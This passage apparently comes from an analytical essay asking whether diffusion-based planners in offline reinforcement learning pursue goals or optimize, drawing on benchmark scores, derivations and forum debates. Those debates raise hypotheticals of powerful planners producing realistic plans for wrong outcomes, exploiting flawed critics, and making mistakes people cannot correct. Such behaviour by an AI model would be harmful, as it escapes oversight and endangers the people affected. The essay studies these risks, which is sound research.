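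This is about half of the test the architecture claim needs. The experimenters changed only the distant goal, and the behaviour changed to suit it. But the recordings cover these mazes thoroughly, so the experiment doesn't show how the planner would behave in places they don't cover.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the Maze2D results. According to *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026), the physics of Maze2D is so simple that scores mostly reflect path planning. Even so, Diffuser needs help with the physics. Chen and colleagues found that its maze code ignores the planned actions and instead uses a hand-written controller to steer the dot along the positions the denoiser planned. When they executed the planned actions directly, the scores dropped sharply.

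Because the planner followed one plan to the end, these tests also did not require it to change plans along the way. *Diffusion ReRoll* (2026) distinguishes this protocol from replanning with guidance, in which the planner keeps producing new plans that reduce the distance to the goal. But in the harder maze tests of *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025), Diffuser did no better with replanning than without it, and some of its plans failed outright. *Plan First, Diffuse Later* (2026) found that adding a conventional graph planner to set the general route helps when the recordings are much shorter than the journey. Diffuser pursues goals within limits, and it reaches those limits fairly quickly as journeys get longer.

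### Locomotion, and the denoiser as a simulator

In the locomotion tasks, three simulated bodies have to move forward, and Diffuser uses its critic instead of a fixed destination. Its average score of 77.5 is level with CQL and IQL, and slightly below the 78.9 of Trajectory Transformer, a planner that predicts trajectories step by step. Diffuser's large lead in the mazes therefore reflects an advantage on long journeys with almost no reward to learn from, rather than a general superiority at getting reward.

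Diffuser did much better than behaviour cloning, which ignores reward. The gap is largest where the recordings include a lot of poor behaviour from early in another policy's training. On one such dataset, for a one-legged hopping body, behaviour cloning scored 18.1 and Diffuser 93.6. On the same kind of data for a running body called HalfCheetah, the scores were 36.6 and 37.7, so guidance does not always help much. These comparisons also involve two different kinds of network, so running Diffuser with its critic switched off would have been a cleaner test of what the critic contributes.

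Janner and colleagues also used the same kind of diffusion model as an ordinary simulator inside conventional planners such as MPPI. They report, in a single sentence and without figures, that the combination performed no better than random. They infer that Diffuser works because modelling and planning happen together, not because it predicts the consequences of actions more accurately.

If they are right, it is hard to describe the denoiser as a neutral map that some other component uses to find a route. When Janner and colleagues used a separate component, MPPI, to find the route, performance collapsed. Another possible explanation is that MPPI tries random variations on action sequences, many of them unlike anything in the recordings, and a network trained only on sensible trajectories may predict nonsensical outcomes for them. That would make the denoiser a poor simulator without making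 it a planner. The experiment fits their reading, but a result reported in one sentence can't settle the matter.

### Making the goal an input

Diffuser keeps the goal outside the network and imposes it during sampling. *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* (Ajay, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Decision Diffuser, whose denoiser instead receives the goal as an input, written $y$. In training, $y$ labels each recording with the return it earned, the constraint it satisfied or the skill it showed. At planning time the user supplies the label. Returns run from 0 to 1, and the user asks for 1 to get good behaviour.

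The method for making the network take this label seriously comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They wanted the effect of classifier guidance without a separate classifier. In Decision Diffuser's version, training hides the label a quarter of the time, so one network learns to guess the noise both with the label and without it. At each denoising step the planner computes both guesses and combines them:

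$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_k, \varnothing, k) + \omega\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_k, y, k) - \epsilon_\theta(x_k, \varnothing, k)\right)$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the hidden label. The difference in the brackets is how the label changes the guess. With $\omega = 1$ the formula gives the labelled guess, and larger values exaggerate the label's effect. Ajay and colleagues used values from 1.2 to 1.8. They also halved the variance of the random noise in each step, which gave higher returns than full noise or none.

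Decision Diffuser plans only states, and a second, smaller network works out the actions between them, which is called *inverse dynamics*. Ajay and colleagues did this because motor commands tend to be jerky and hard to denoise. They tested it on a simulated arm pushing a cube to a target. Planning the actions directly worked just as well when the commands were smooth changes of position, but when they were joint torques, it succeeded 72 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for inverse dynamics.

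No part of this training rewards a high return. The loss is the usual squared error on the noise, plus a squared error on the actions, and the network learns from bad recordings as well as good ones as long as their labels are right. Yet on the locomotion tasks Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8, ahead of Trajectory Transformer at 78.9 and CQL at 77.6. Ajay and colleagues reported 75.3 for Diffuser on these tasks, slightly below the figure in the original Diffuser paper. On two datasets from a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm has to move objects such as a kettle and a microwave door into the right positions, Decision Diffuser averaged 61 and CQL 51.2.

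So a network trained only on prediction errors can learn to produce high-reward behaviour on request. It is less clear whether this counts against the objective claim. The training objective does not favour a return of 1 over a return of 0.2, and a network given the label 0.2 should, in principle, produce a mediocre plan. This is much what porby's account of goal agnosticism would predict, with the label determining how good the plan is.

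Decision Diffuser can also pursue combinations of goals that nobody demonstrated together. For each goal, the planner computes the difference between the labelled and unlabelled guesses. It then adds these differences together. In one test, the training data held journeys that ended inside a large circle and journeys that ended outside a smaller circle within it. When Ajay and colleagues asked for both at once, 91 per cent of the plans ended in the ring between the two circles. Some of the recorded journeys may well have ended in the ring too, which makes the result less impressive.

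The block-stacking test is more demanding. Ajay and colleagues trained the system on 10,000 demonstrations, each of which satisfied one constraint, such as having one particular block higher than another. It then satisfied single constraints in about 60 per cent of attempts, compared with 52 for Diffuser, and did equally well, at about 64 per cent, on groups of constraints that no demonstration had covered. With a simulated four-legged robot, combining two gaits gave runs that switched between them, with roughly a 60–40 split of the time. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which gait got the larger share.)

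The combining is done by the arithmetic around the network. When Ajay and colleagues merged the two gait labels into one and fed that to the denoiser, it produced no gait, because it had never been trained on such a label. If two goals are incompatible, the plans are incoherent. A person who understood both requests might say that they conflict, or choose one.

Later planners accept goals in more natural forms. The planner in *Language Control Diffusion* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2022) takes written instructions, and it completed 88.7 per cent of tasks on CALVIN, a robotics benchmark. Its denoiser plans a series of intermediate goals in a compressed form, and a separate policy carries them out, because Diffuser did not work directly on camera images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the training objective of a generative model, which "has no notion of the underlying task",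 so the network models irrelevant details of a scene as closely as the ones that matter. Their criticism is close to the objective claim.

The planner in *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) receives an image of the current scene and a goal image showing the desired scene. It generates a video connecting the two and uses inverse dynamics to turn successive frames into robot arm movements. It can handle pairs of images that never appeared together in training, without retraining.

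### The argument in premises

Neither Janner and colleagues nor Ajay and colleagues claim to have built agents in the sense that worries writers on AI safety. The argument from their results would go like this:

1. A system pursues a goal, in the behavioural sense, if it takes a goal, produces a course of action that reaches it, and changes course when the goal changes.
2. Diffuser and Decision Diffuser do these things.
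3. Both produce their plans by denoising, with networks trained on denoising error.
4. Therefore a system can pursue goals even though its plans come from a network trained only to remove noise.

Supposing a goal helps to predict behaviour in the maze with moving targets, since someone who knows the target can predict the dot's route far better than someone who doesn't. The obvious objection to the first premise is that it counts too many systems as pursuing goals. A car's satellite navigation accepts a destination, finds a route and finds another if the driver enters a new address, yet few people worry about its goals. But the behavioural sense was always meant to cover simple cases, and anyone who wants to exclude satellite navigation needs the mechanistic sense or some further condition, such as goals that persist without a user.

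The second premise is true within the limits of the experiments. Both systems fail fairly often, but a mouse can pursue cheese even if it sometimes turns away from it. A more serious gap is that the maze targets changed only between episodes. Diffuser would very likely respond to a change during an episode if it replanned after every action, as it does in the locomotion tasks, but the maze results don't demonstrate this.

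The maze version of Diffuser is a better example for the third premise than the locomotion version. The locomotion version uses a critic trained to predict reward to guide every denoising step, so a sceptic can attribute the goal pursuit to the critic. The maze version has only the denoiser, two columns of the plan overwritten with the start and goal states, and a controller that follows the path. Decision Diffuser also has no critic, and its denoiser takes the goal as an input.

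The conclusion refutes the view that denoising cannot be part of goal pursuit. It also seriously weakens the architecture claim, because parallel refinement is how a distant goal affects the first step in Diffuser. But a person supplied the goal in every one of these experiments, and the more careful writers on the other side, including porby, could accept all four lines because their claims concern the predictor, not what people build around it.

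## The reply that the goal lies outside the denoiser

The best reply from people who think a denoiser has no goals is that the planner as a whole pursues a goal, but the denoiser inside it does not. On this view, the goal lies in the *wrapper*, meaning everything around the network: the guidance, the critic, the code that picks a plan, or the destination a user supplies. The denoiser only generates plausible movement, and it would serve a different goal equally well with a different wrapper.

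Diffuser appears to keep the goal outside the denoiser, because Janner and colleagues could give their maze planner new targets without retraining it. The main evidence against a clean split between goal and denoiser is that the same kind of network performs poorly when used as a plain simulator.

A goal could also come from the data or from the training method. If every recording shows somebody stacking blocks, the goal comes from the data, and a network that copies the recordings faithfully will generate block stacking too. If training rewards the network for high returns, the goal comes from the training method, because the network then generates some outcomes more often than they appear in its recordings. In both cases the goal ends up in the weights. A rough test is to remove the wrapper and see what the denoiser generates by itself.

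### Picking one plan out of fifty

Lu and colleagues ran something close to this test while looking for the best way to build a diffusion planner. They trained more than 6,000 diffusion models on simulated tasks from the D4RL collection, searched for the strongest combination of design choices, and named the winning design Diffusion Veteran. They then changed one choice at a time to see how much each mattered.

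It consists of three networks that learn separately from the same recordings. A denoiser learns to generate sequences of future states, spaced several moments apart. An inverse dynamics network learns which action leads from one state towards the next. A critic learns to predict the return that followed each recorded sequence. The planner then repeats these steps:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Generate $N$ plans from different random noise, fixing only the first state of each. The default $N$ is 50.
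3. Score every finished plan with the critic and keep the best one.
4. Give the inverse dynamics network the current state and the next state in that plan, and execute the action it outputs.

In Diffuser's reward-guided version, the critic's gradient changes the plan at every denoising step, so it is hard to tell what each network contributed. Diffusion Veteran's critic, by contrast, receives only finished plans. The search for a high return happens in a few lines of ordinary code outside the denoiser, so this is close to the clearest example the defenders could use.

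The critic can't improve a plan, though, so the denoiser has to supply a good one. If one plan in 20 is good, a batch of 50 has about a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one good plan. If only one in 1,000 is good, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

Lu and colleagues compared selection to the two kinds of guidance and to no guidance. In Kitchen, the simulated robot arm moves kitchen objects; in AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot moves through a maze; and Maze2D is the task with the moving dot. The researchers checked their conclusions on Adroit, a set of eight tasks for a simulated robot hand.

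| Task | No guidance | Classifier guidance | Classifier-free guidance | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 52.0 | 59.9 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 50.6 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 37.2 | 107.4 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| Adroit | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

The comparison slightly favours selection, because the figures in the top three rows use the spacing between planned states that worked best for it. With other spacings, classifier-free guidance scored 88.6 in Kitchen, ahead of selection, and classifier guidance scored 127.3 in Maze2D. Lu and colleagues suggest that selection wins when the recordings include plenty of near-optimal behaviour, which Kitchen's mostly lack. That fits the arithmetic above, because selection fails when good plans are too rare to appear in the batch.

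The column without guidance is the most useful for locating the goal. In Maze2D, removing the critic cuts the score from 163.6 to 37.2, so the defenders are right that nearly all the goal pursuit in that system depends on the wrapper. In AntMaze, the score falls only from 83.2 to 68.3. The smaller drop may have more to do with scoring than with goals. An AntMaze episode counts as a success if the robot reaches the target at all, and a robot that walks competently around a maze will sometimes do that by accident. A Maze2D score depends on how long the dot stays at the target, which is less likely to happen by luck.

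### A policy that doesn't look ahead

If the goal is in the critic, the plan may not matter. Lu and colleagues also compare planners with Diffusion-QL, a diffusion policy that outputs one action at a time and learns from both the recordings and a critic. The table lists Diffusion-QL's scores, taken from a later replication, next to those of the two planners.

| System | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D | Locomotion |
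|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 | 77.5 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 | 83.5 |
| Diffusion-QL | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 | 89.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that planning is better in the first three sets of tasks, which need long-term planning, and that policies are better at locomotion. Their evidence is good for Kitchen but thin for the mazes. The 2.7-point gap in AntMaze is small compared with the differences between implementations. The original Diffusion-QL scored only 64.6 there. In *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ki, Oh and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Diffusion Veteran. Their version scored 79.9 in AntMaze and 158.5 in Maze2D, both slightly below the replicated Diffusion-QL.

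So a system can reach a distant target about as well without an explicit plan as with one. It still needs some knowledge of which actions lead where, and that knowledge is presumably in the critic, which has learned how much reward tends to follow each action in each state. Far from the target, the actions with the highest estimates are the ones that begin a good route, so a robot that keeps taking them will arrive without ever generating the whole route.

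This partly supports the defenders, since both systems get their direction from a critic. But Diffusion Veteran uses its critic after the denoiser has finished, whereas Diffusion-QL uses one to train the denoiser, so some of the direction ends up in the denoiser's weights. A critic also isn't essential, since Diffuser's maze version reached its targets without one.

An explicit plan seems to add flexibility. A planner can accept a different endpoint, whereas Diffusion-QL learns from rewards for one target and would need new training for another. The benchmark keeps the target fixed, so it doesn't measure this advantage. The scores show that the presence or absence of a plan is a poor guide to where the goal is, but not that plans are irrelevant to goal pursuit.

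### Recordings that already contain a goal

The defenders' reply works best when the recordings have no common purpose, but the recordings in Janner and colleagues' block-stacking experiment had one. A conventional task planner generated 10,000 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm stacking blocks. Janner and colleagues trained one denoiser on these demonstrations and used it for three tasks. The arm had to build the tallest tower it could, stack the blocks in a specified order, or move them from one arrangement to another.

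For the tallest tower, they used no guidance and drew plans from the trajectory prior, expecting these to resemble the task planner's behaviour. For the other two tasks, they added two guidance functions. One was a classifier that detected whether a given block was on top of another and pushed the end of the plan towards the requested arrangement. The other favoured plans in which the arm touched the correct block during the first 64 timesteps.

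The unguided planner scored 58.7 at building towers, on a scale where a random policy scores zero and 100 is perfect. CQL, which learned from a reward for each successful placement, scored 24.4 on the same task. The denoiser therefore built towers fairly well with no reward, critic or requested end state. The guided planner scored 45.6 on ordered stacking and 58.9 on rearrangement, but the three tasks differ in difficulty, so comparing these scores doesn't measure how much guidance helps.

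Lu and colleagues give a more striking example in their robot-hand experiments. In one task, the hand must pick up a ball and carry it to a target, with both in random positions. They trained a denoiser on runs of an expert policy that could do this. The denoiser scored 106.8 without guidance and 108.9 when a critic selected the plans. For opening a door, the scores were 103.7 and 104.7. The critic made a larger difference in driving a nail, where it raised the score from 105.7 to 125.8.

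In the ball task, the target reaches the planner only as part of the state the robot observes. The hand carries the ball to whichever side the target is on. This is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, and removing the critic hardly changes it. Without the critic, the wrapper is a loop that observes the state, generates a plan and computes the next action, and nothing in it favours one destination for the ball over another.

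There is a mathematical reason why behaviour alone can't always locate the goal. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the distribution of trajectories that people would produce without any purpose. Suppose that demonstrators who care about a total reward $r(\tau)$ favour high-reward trajectories in this way:

$$p_{\text{demo}}(\tau) \propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)}$$

This is the same formula that Diffuser uses for planning with reward. A perfect denoiser trained on these demonstrations and sampled without guidance would therefore produce the same plans, with the same frequencies, as one trained on purposeless movement and guided by the reward. Someone watching the robot could tell the two systems apart only if an engineer removed the guidance or tried to replace it with guidance towards something else.

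So a denoiser isn't always indifferent to the goal, and it doesn't serve every goal equally well. Guidance reweights what the recordings make likely, so it can do little for a goal that requires movements unlike any in them. A network trained only on tower-building also seems unlikely to be goal agnostic, as porby's concession about predicting one particular person would suggest.

The objective claim still holds, however. If the demonstrator had knocked towers down, the same loss would have produced a denoiser that knocked them down. The stacking results also suggest an adjustable default rather than a fixed preference, because guidance could often steer the same network towards arrangements that a user chose. Neither group ran a blocked-route experiment, which would be needed to show whether the network would get round an obstacle to finish a tower.

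### A network that learns what high returns look like

Diffuser's denoiser does not need to encode the reward, because a separate critic supplies it. Decision Diffuser has no critic, so its denoiser's weights must link the requested return to the behaviour. The user asks for a return of 1 whether success means running forwards or opening a microwave, and the denoiser learns which behaviour earns that return by training on labelled recordings.

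Suppose an engineer has a robot that runs forwards and wants it to run backwards, and the recordings include both directions. With Diffuser, the engineer can keep the same denoiser and train a new critic. Decision Diffuser's denoiser is specific to the reward it was trained on, so the engineer has to relabel the recordings with their returns under the new reward and retrain the denoiser.

Even so, it doesn't seem to have acquired a drive towards high returns. Lu and colleagues' tests show how much this kind of conditioning depends on the user. The return a robot can still earn changes as a task progresses, but the label stays fixed. Always setting the label to 1 sometimes produced unrealistic or unstable plans, so they tried labels from 0.5 to 1.5 on each task, as well as different guidance strengths. For the robot hand, they tested 35 combinations of label and strength on every task to find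 Decision Diffuser's best settings. It then averaged 71.2, slightly ahead of Diffusion Veteran's 69.5.

A system that pursued reward for its own sake would presumably not depend so much on someone finding the right number to enter. This is modest evidence, because a network can pursue something incompetently, but it is consistent with a loss that does not favour high labels over low ones.

The idea that the denoiser contains nothing about the goal is wrong here. The conditional version of goal agnosticism holds up well, because the network has learned how to behave under many different labels and has no evident preference about which one it gets. This version is less reassuring than the stronger one, since anyone who can enter a numerical label can now request the behaviour.

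### Rewarding the denoiser itself

Researchers can also use reinforcement learning to improve what a denoiser generates, and this need not change its weights. Ki and colleagues developed a method called Prior Guidance, which freezes a trained denoiser and learns where to start it. They use a sampler that adds no fresh noise along the way, so the starting noise determines the whole plan. Some starting points lead to good plans and others to poor ones. A separate network observes the current state and learns to propose the good ones:

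$$\max_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_{x_K \sim p_\psi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[V(g_s(x_K))\right] - \alpha\, D\left(p_\psi(\cdot\mid s),\, \mathcal{N}(0,I)\right)$$

Here $x_K$ is the starting noise, $p_\psi$ is the learned distribution it is drawn from, $g_s$ is the frozen denoising process, and $V$ is the critic. The last term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises starting noise that differs too much from the Gaussian noise used in training. To save computation, Ki and colleagues train another critic to predict a plan's value directly from its starting noise, so the learning signal does not have to pass back through the denoising steps.

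Prior Guidance generates one plan per decision instead of 50. It outscored Ki and colleagues' own version of Diffusion Veteran by 83.4 to 79.9 in AntMaze, 164.6 to 158.5 in Maze2D and 81.3 to 74.8 in Kitchen. Evidently, a planner can get very good results from reward training while its denoiser stays unchanged.

This supports the defenders, but it also shows how small the wrapper around the denoiser can be. Once the starting noise is set, the denoiser runs without a critic, a label or a fixed endpoint, and its steps look like ordinary unguided sampling. An engineer could combine the noise network and the denoiser into one network without changing any of the plans. Whether the goal would then be "outside the denoiser" depends on where one draws the boundary, which seems a weak basis for a claim about safety.

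Diffusion-QL, by contrast, changes the denoiser's weights. In simplified form, its loss is the usual denoising error minus a reward term:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) - \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s, a_\theta)\right]$$

The action $a_\theta$ is the finished action that the denoiser produces from noise in state $s$, and the critic $Q$ estimates the return that follows it. Training adjusts the weights so that finished actions score higher, while the denoising term keeps them close to the recorded ones, and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two. A denoiser trained this way would take the rare but highly rewarded shortcut from the earlier example more often than it appears in the recordings, even without added guidance.

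The method takes a lot of computation because the learning signal has to travel back through every denoising step. Ki and colleagues found that training a whole planner this way took up to ten times as long as Prior Guidance in AntMaze. They say this is why most such work has dealt with policies, whose outputs are much smaller than a planner's.

Reward training can work very well. Diffusion-QL scores 89.1 on locomotion, compared with 83.5 for Diffusion Veteran. But the results are uneven. On the robot hand, Lu and colleagues found that Diffusion-QL averaged 44.8 with its default learning rate and 62.3 after they tuned the rate, while their planner averaged 60.9 without guidance. Reward training clearly biases the network towards some outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will achieve them.

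The reply that the goal lies outside the denoiser fails for one trained like this. The objective claim concerns training on denoising error alone, so it isn't false, but it doesn't apply here. The network may have been goal-agnostic before the reward term took effect, and that may matter to a developer who keeps the earlier copy, but it has little bearing on the network now choosing the robot's actions.

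AdaptDiffuser is harder to classify. This version of Diffuser generates plans, selects good ones and trains its denoiser further on them. According to the scores that Lu and colleagues collected, this raised the Maze2D average from 119.5 to 144.3 and the locomotion average from 77.5 to 83.3, but AntMaze fell from 13.3 to 8.0. The extra training can use the ordinary denoising loss, with no reward term, because the preference for high reward enters through the choice of plans to train on.

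## Whether sampling under a condition is a form of optimization

A planner that keeps the best of 50 plans is clearly searching, and so is a training run that adjusts a denoiser to raise a critic's score. Guided denoising is harder to classify because it draws a random plan from a distribution that the reward has reshaped. The sampling claim implies that a random draw optimizes nothing, whatever the distribution. This is true when the sampler has no condition to meet, but becomes less true as the condition gets harder to meet.

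### Sampling without a condition

A commenter on an AI safety forum claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion has a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much a system prefers them. The commenter's reason was that a diffusion model learns the slope of a probability density. If the density is the utility and each denoising step is an action, the model seems to climb towards images with higher utility.

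Another participant replied that the network does learn the slope of the log density, but that the sampler never searches for the density's highest point. Searching for the most probable image would at best return a single, unusually typical picture, and at worst an adversarial example that exploits the network's errors. The commenter agreed and withdrew the claim.

A biased coin shows why the reply is correct. If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but sampling by flipping the coin will give about 60 heads and practically never 100. Similarly, a good sampler produces outputs that are typical of its data, and these can look very different from the most probable output.

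The participant who replied also accepted that many things have a utility function in the loose sense that consistent preferences describe them well. This loose sense is close to the behavioural sense of goal-directedness, and a denoiser trained on people stacking blocks may satisfy it. But the denoiser's preference comes from the data, and sampling adds nothing to it.

### Guidance as a trade-off

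Suppose someone wants plans with a high return $J(\tau)$ but doesn't want to stray far from the trajectory prior $p(\tau)$. They can choose any distribution over plans, $q(\tau)$, and they pay a price for moving it away from the prior. The usual measure of the distance is the *KL divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(\tau) - \ln p(\tau)]$, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The problem is then

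$$\max_q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[J(\tau)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the price of leaving the prior, so a larger $\lambda$ means weaker guidance. (In Diffuser's planning loop, the same letter stood for the strength of the guidance.)

To solve it, define a candidate answer, with $Z$ as the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

$$q^*(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,e^{J(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

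Taking logarithms gives $\ln p = \ln q^* - J/\lambda + \ln Z$. After substituting this into the problem, the two terms in $J$ cancel, which leaves

$$\lambda \ln Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

Only the second term depends on $q$. It is never positive and equals zero when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the best distribution.

Diffuser's guidance approximates the distribution $q^*$ when $\lambda = 1$ and $J$ is the total reward. A perfect guided sampler would therefore draw plans from the solution to an optimization problem. When $J$ is the same for every plan, the solution is the prior, so plain sampling optimizes nothing.

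Researchers call this general approach *control as inference*, which Sergey Levine reviewed in a 2018 tutorial. They treat success as already observed and infer which actions probably led to it. In 2022, Tomasz Korbak and two colleagues made a related argument that training a language model with a reward and a KL penalty is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. The mathematics supports describing the process as either inference or optimization, so calling a planner a sampler or an inference engine doesn't show that it isn't optimizing.

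For example, a planner might choose among three routes. In the recordings, the usual route has probability 0.90 and reward 0, a side route has probability 0.09 and reward 5, and a shortcut has probability 0.01 and reward 8. The table gives their probabilities under $q^*$.

| Price of leaving the prior | Usual route | Side route | Shortcut | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
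| $\lambda = 5$ | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.4 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 6.9 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | under 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 7.9 |

At $\lambda = 5$ the planner still behaves much like the recordings it was trained on. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it takes the best route 98 times in 100, and hardly anyone watching could distinguish it from a system that searches for the best route and takes it. A route with a prior probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its return, because zero times any weight is zero.

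Simulated annealing, an optimization method from 1983, finds good solutions by drawing samples while gradually lowering a temperature, which is equivalent to $\lambda$. For some families of functions, drawing samples is easier than finding the optimum, but mainly when $\lambda$ is high. As $\lambda$ falls, the samples concentrate on the optimum and become harder to draw.

### One plan or a distribution of plans

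The strongest objection to this derivation came up in another forum discussion. One participant argued that sampling from a conditional model and searching for the highest-scoring input are very different code with very different outputs. Another replied with essentially the derivation above. The first participant then accepted that conditioning solves a maximization problem over distributions, but denied that a conditional sample solves any maximization problem over individual samples.

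A third participant gave the example of someone who wants GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. If they sampled five essays and kept the most positive one, it would probably read well. If they instead searched every possible essay for the best combination of positive sentiment and probability, they would probably get the word "good" 600 times. The participant took this as a counterexample to the equivalence. The reply was that the KL penalty applies to a whole distribution and can't be rewritten as a score for one essay at a time.

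Sampling from $q^*$ differs in practice from searching for the single best plan. The search returns the same plan every time, however strange, whereas $q^*$ keeps some variety and gives little weight to strange plans unless their scores are very high. But the objection shows only that guided sampling isn't *maximal* optimization. At $\lambda = 1$, the planner in the table raises its average return from 0.5 to 6.9 by favouring plans for their return. It seems odd to deny that this is optimization just because the planner sometimes takes the side route.

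One participant pointed out that the equivalence is trivially true if the score can be chosen to fit the output. Any function counts as a search if its actual output scores one and everything else scores zero. That standard is useless because even a bottle cap would count as an optimizer. The derivation is more informative because its score is the return, which somebody chose before seeing what the planner would do.

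### Measuring selection in bits

A user may also impose a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as "ends at the exit". The simplest way to sample under such a condition is to generate plans without regard to it and discard those that fail. If one plan in 1,000 meets the condition, finding one takes 1,000 attempts on average.

Information theory measures this selection in bits, with each bit halving the share of plans that remain. If plans from the prior meet condition $E$ with probability $P(E)$, conditioning on $E$ applies $-\log_2 P(E)$ bits of selection. A one-in-1,000 outcome takes about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20. This number equals the KL divergence of the conditioned distribution from the prior, so the same measure works for the three-route planner, which applies 0.1 bits at $\lambda = 5$, 4.5 at $\lambda = 1$ and 6.4 at $\lambda = 0.5$. Always taking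 the shortcut would require 6.6 bits.

Suppose a programmer generates a million plans and keeps the one that reaches the exit. Most people would readily call this a search. An ideal conditional sampler produces plans with the same frequencies, but without generating the failures. If the programmer's procedure is a search for the exit, the sampler is at least doing the same job, though perhaps in a very different way.

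The measure depends on the prior. If every recording already ends at the exit, asking for plans that end there adds zero bits, however purposeful the robot looks. The measure includes only what the condition adds and excludes any goal already in the data.

In another discussion, a participant said that sampling becomes equivalent to optimization in theory when the condition picks out an extremely unlikely region. For example, one could learn the joint distribution of rewards and trajectories, then sample a trajectory conditioned on a very high reward. Someone else questioned whether this works with a learned distribution, since a network learns very little about regions absent from its training data.

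In the first participant's example, random button presses in a video game might have less than a one-in-a-googol chance ($10^{-100}$) of beating even the first minor boss. A perfect model of random play, conditioned on victory, would beat the boss, which would take more than 332 bits of selection. But a network trained on a million random games would have no wins in its training data, so nothing in its loss would make its predictions about winning accurate.

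The participants broadly agreed that sampling under a demanding condition amounts to optimization in theory, but that a learned model may not be able to do it. A million independent recordings should contain examples of outcomes as rare as about one in a million, which corresponds to about 20 bits of optimization. For rarer outcomes, the sampler depends on how its network generalises, for instance by joining parts of different recordings. A planner can therefore fail to optimize because its network generalises poorly, but this is not the reason the sampling claim gives.

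### The argument over maximally face-like faces

In 2022, forum users argued at length about diffusion planners and optimization while discussing a post that collected counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk from AI. One counterargument was that human values may not be as fragile as that case assumes. The post compared them to computer-generated faces. Leaving out the nose would ruin a face, but face generators don't leave out noses. A critic replied that he would be impressed when the *maximally* face-like image, according to such a system, looked human.

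One forum writer thought this reply misunderstood modern systems. Older techniques pushed an image towards whatever a classifier scored as most face-like, and the results were grotesque. A diffusion model instead combines a generator that produces realistic images with a discriminator that measures how well they match the user's request. Improving the generator makes the images more realistic, and improving the discriminator makes them match the request more closely, but neither makes them grotesque.

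He then applied the comparison to diffusion planners, where the denoiser is the generator and the critic is the discriminator. He expected two main kinds of failure, one harmless and one dangerous. The harmless kind occurs when the critic has too much weight and the planner produces an unrealistic plan, which fails when someone tries to carry it out. The dangerous kind occurs when the critic is too poor at evaluating plans and the planner produces a realistic plan for the wrong outcome, like an image model that draws a lifelike corpse when someone asks for a happy child.

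He called these systems planning agents, described the critic as the part that steers the future towards targets, and thought a sufficiently capable version would be a superhuman planner. He was therefore not defending the view that denoising is not agency. He claimed that such an agent would not exploit flaws in its objective the way a hard search does. When he first raised the idea, he wasn't sure anyone had tried planning by diffusion, although Diffuser had appeared a few months earlier.

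One of his critics agreed that an unguided face model doesn't optimize for faces, but said that guidance does, with the prior acting as a restraint. The prior makes the output more typical but lowers its quality. This does little harm when the user wants a typical face, but a planner restrained in this way can't do anything very different from what people have done before, and the critic thought that most good futures would look strange to us now. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish images when guided towards a face. Testing this prediction would distinguish between the two views better than most of the arguments did.

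Another critic worried about *distribution shift*, which occurs when a system meets situations unlike its training data. An occasional bad picture from an image generator does little harm, because someone will notice and fix the model, but a powerful planner's mistake might be impossible to correct. The same critic argued that a model of what humans would do can't propose plans that no human would think of, and will repeat human mistakes. The writer answered that a planner could train on imagined trajectories from a learned model of the world instead of human recordings. The writer added that developers could retrain the critic model as the generator improved, and test everything in a sealed simulation first. Training on imagined trajectories would remove the human limits, but also much of the reassurance that comes from human data.

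A further objection was that diffusion planning is too weak to matter. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible moves branch by branch and focuses on the promising ones, is far better at finding the rare plans with very high value. The objector added that tree search tends to exploit errors in its model of the world because it optimizes so hard. The writer replied that tree search would not scale as well as a planner made entirely of neural networks. Researchers have since combined the two methods, as in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, so diffusion planners' current weakness at search is not a permanent safeguard.

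Much of the disagreement comes from using "more optimization" for two different things. One is improving the sampler, with more denoising steps or a better network, while $\lambda$ stays fixed. This only brings the samples closer to $q^*$, so the writer is right that it doesn't lead to the maximally face-like face. The other is lowering $\lambda$, which moves $q^*$ itself towards whatever the critic scores highest. His opponents are right about this, and he seems to have accepted it. He wrote that giving the discriminator more weight in a diffusion planner produces trajectories with higher utility that are increasingly unrealistic. He regarded this as misusing a setting, but people who build planners adjust that setting all the time to get higher scores.

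### What happens as the pressure rises

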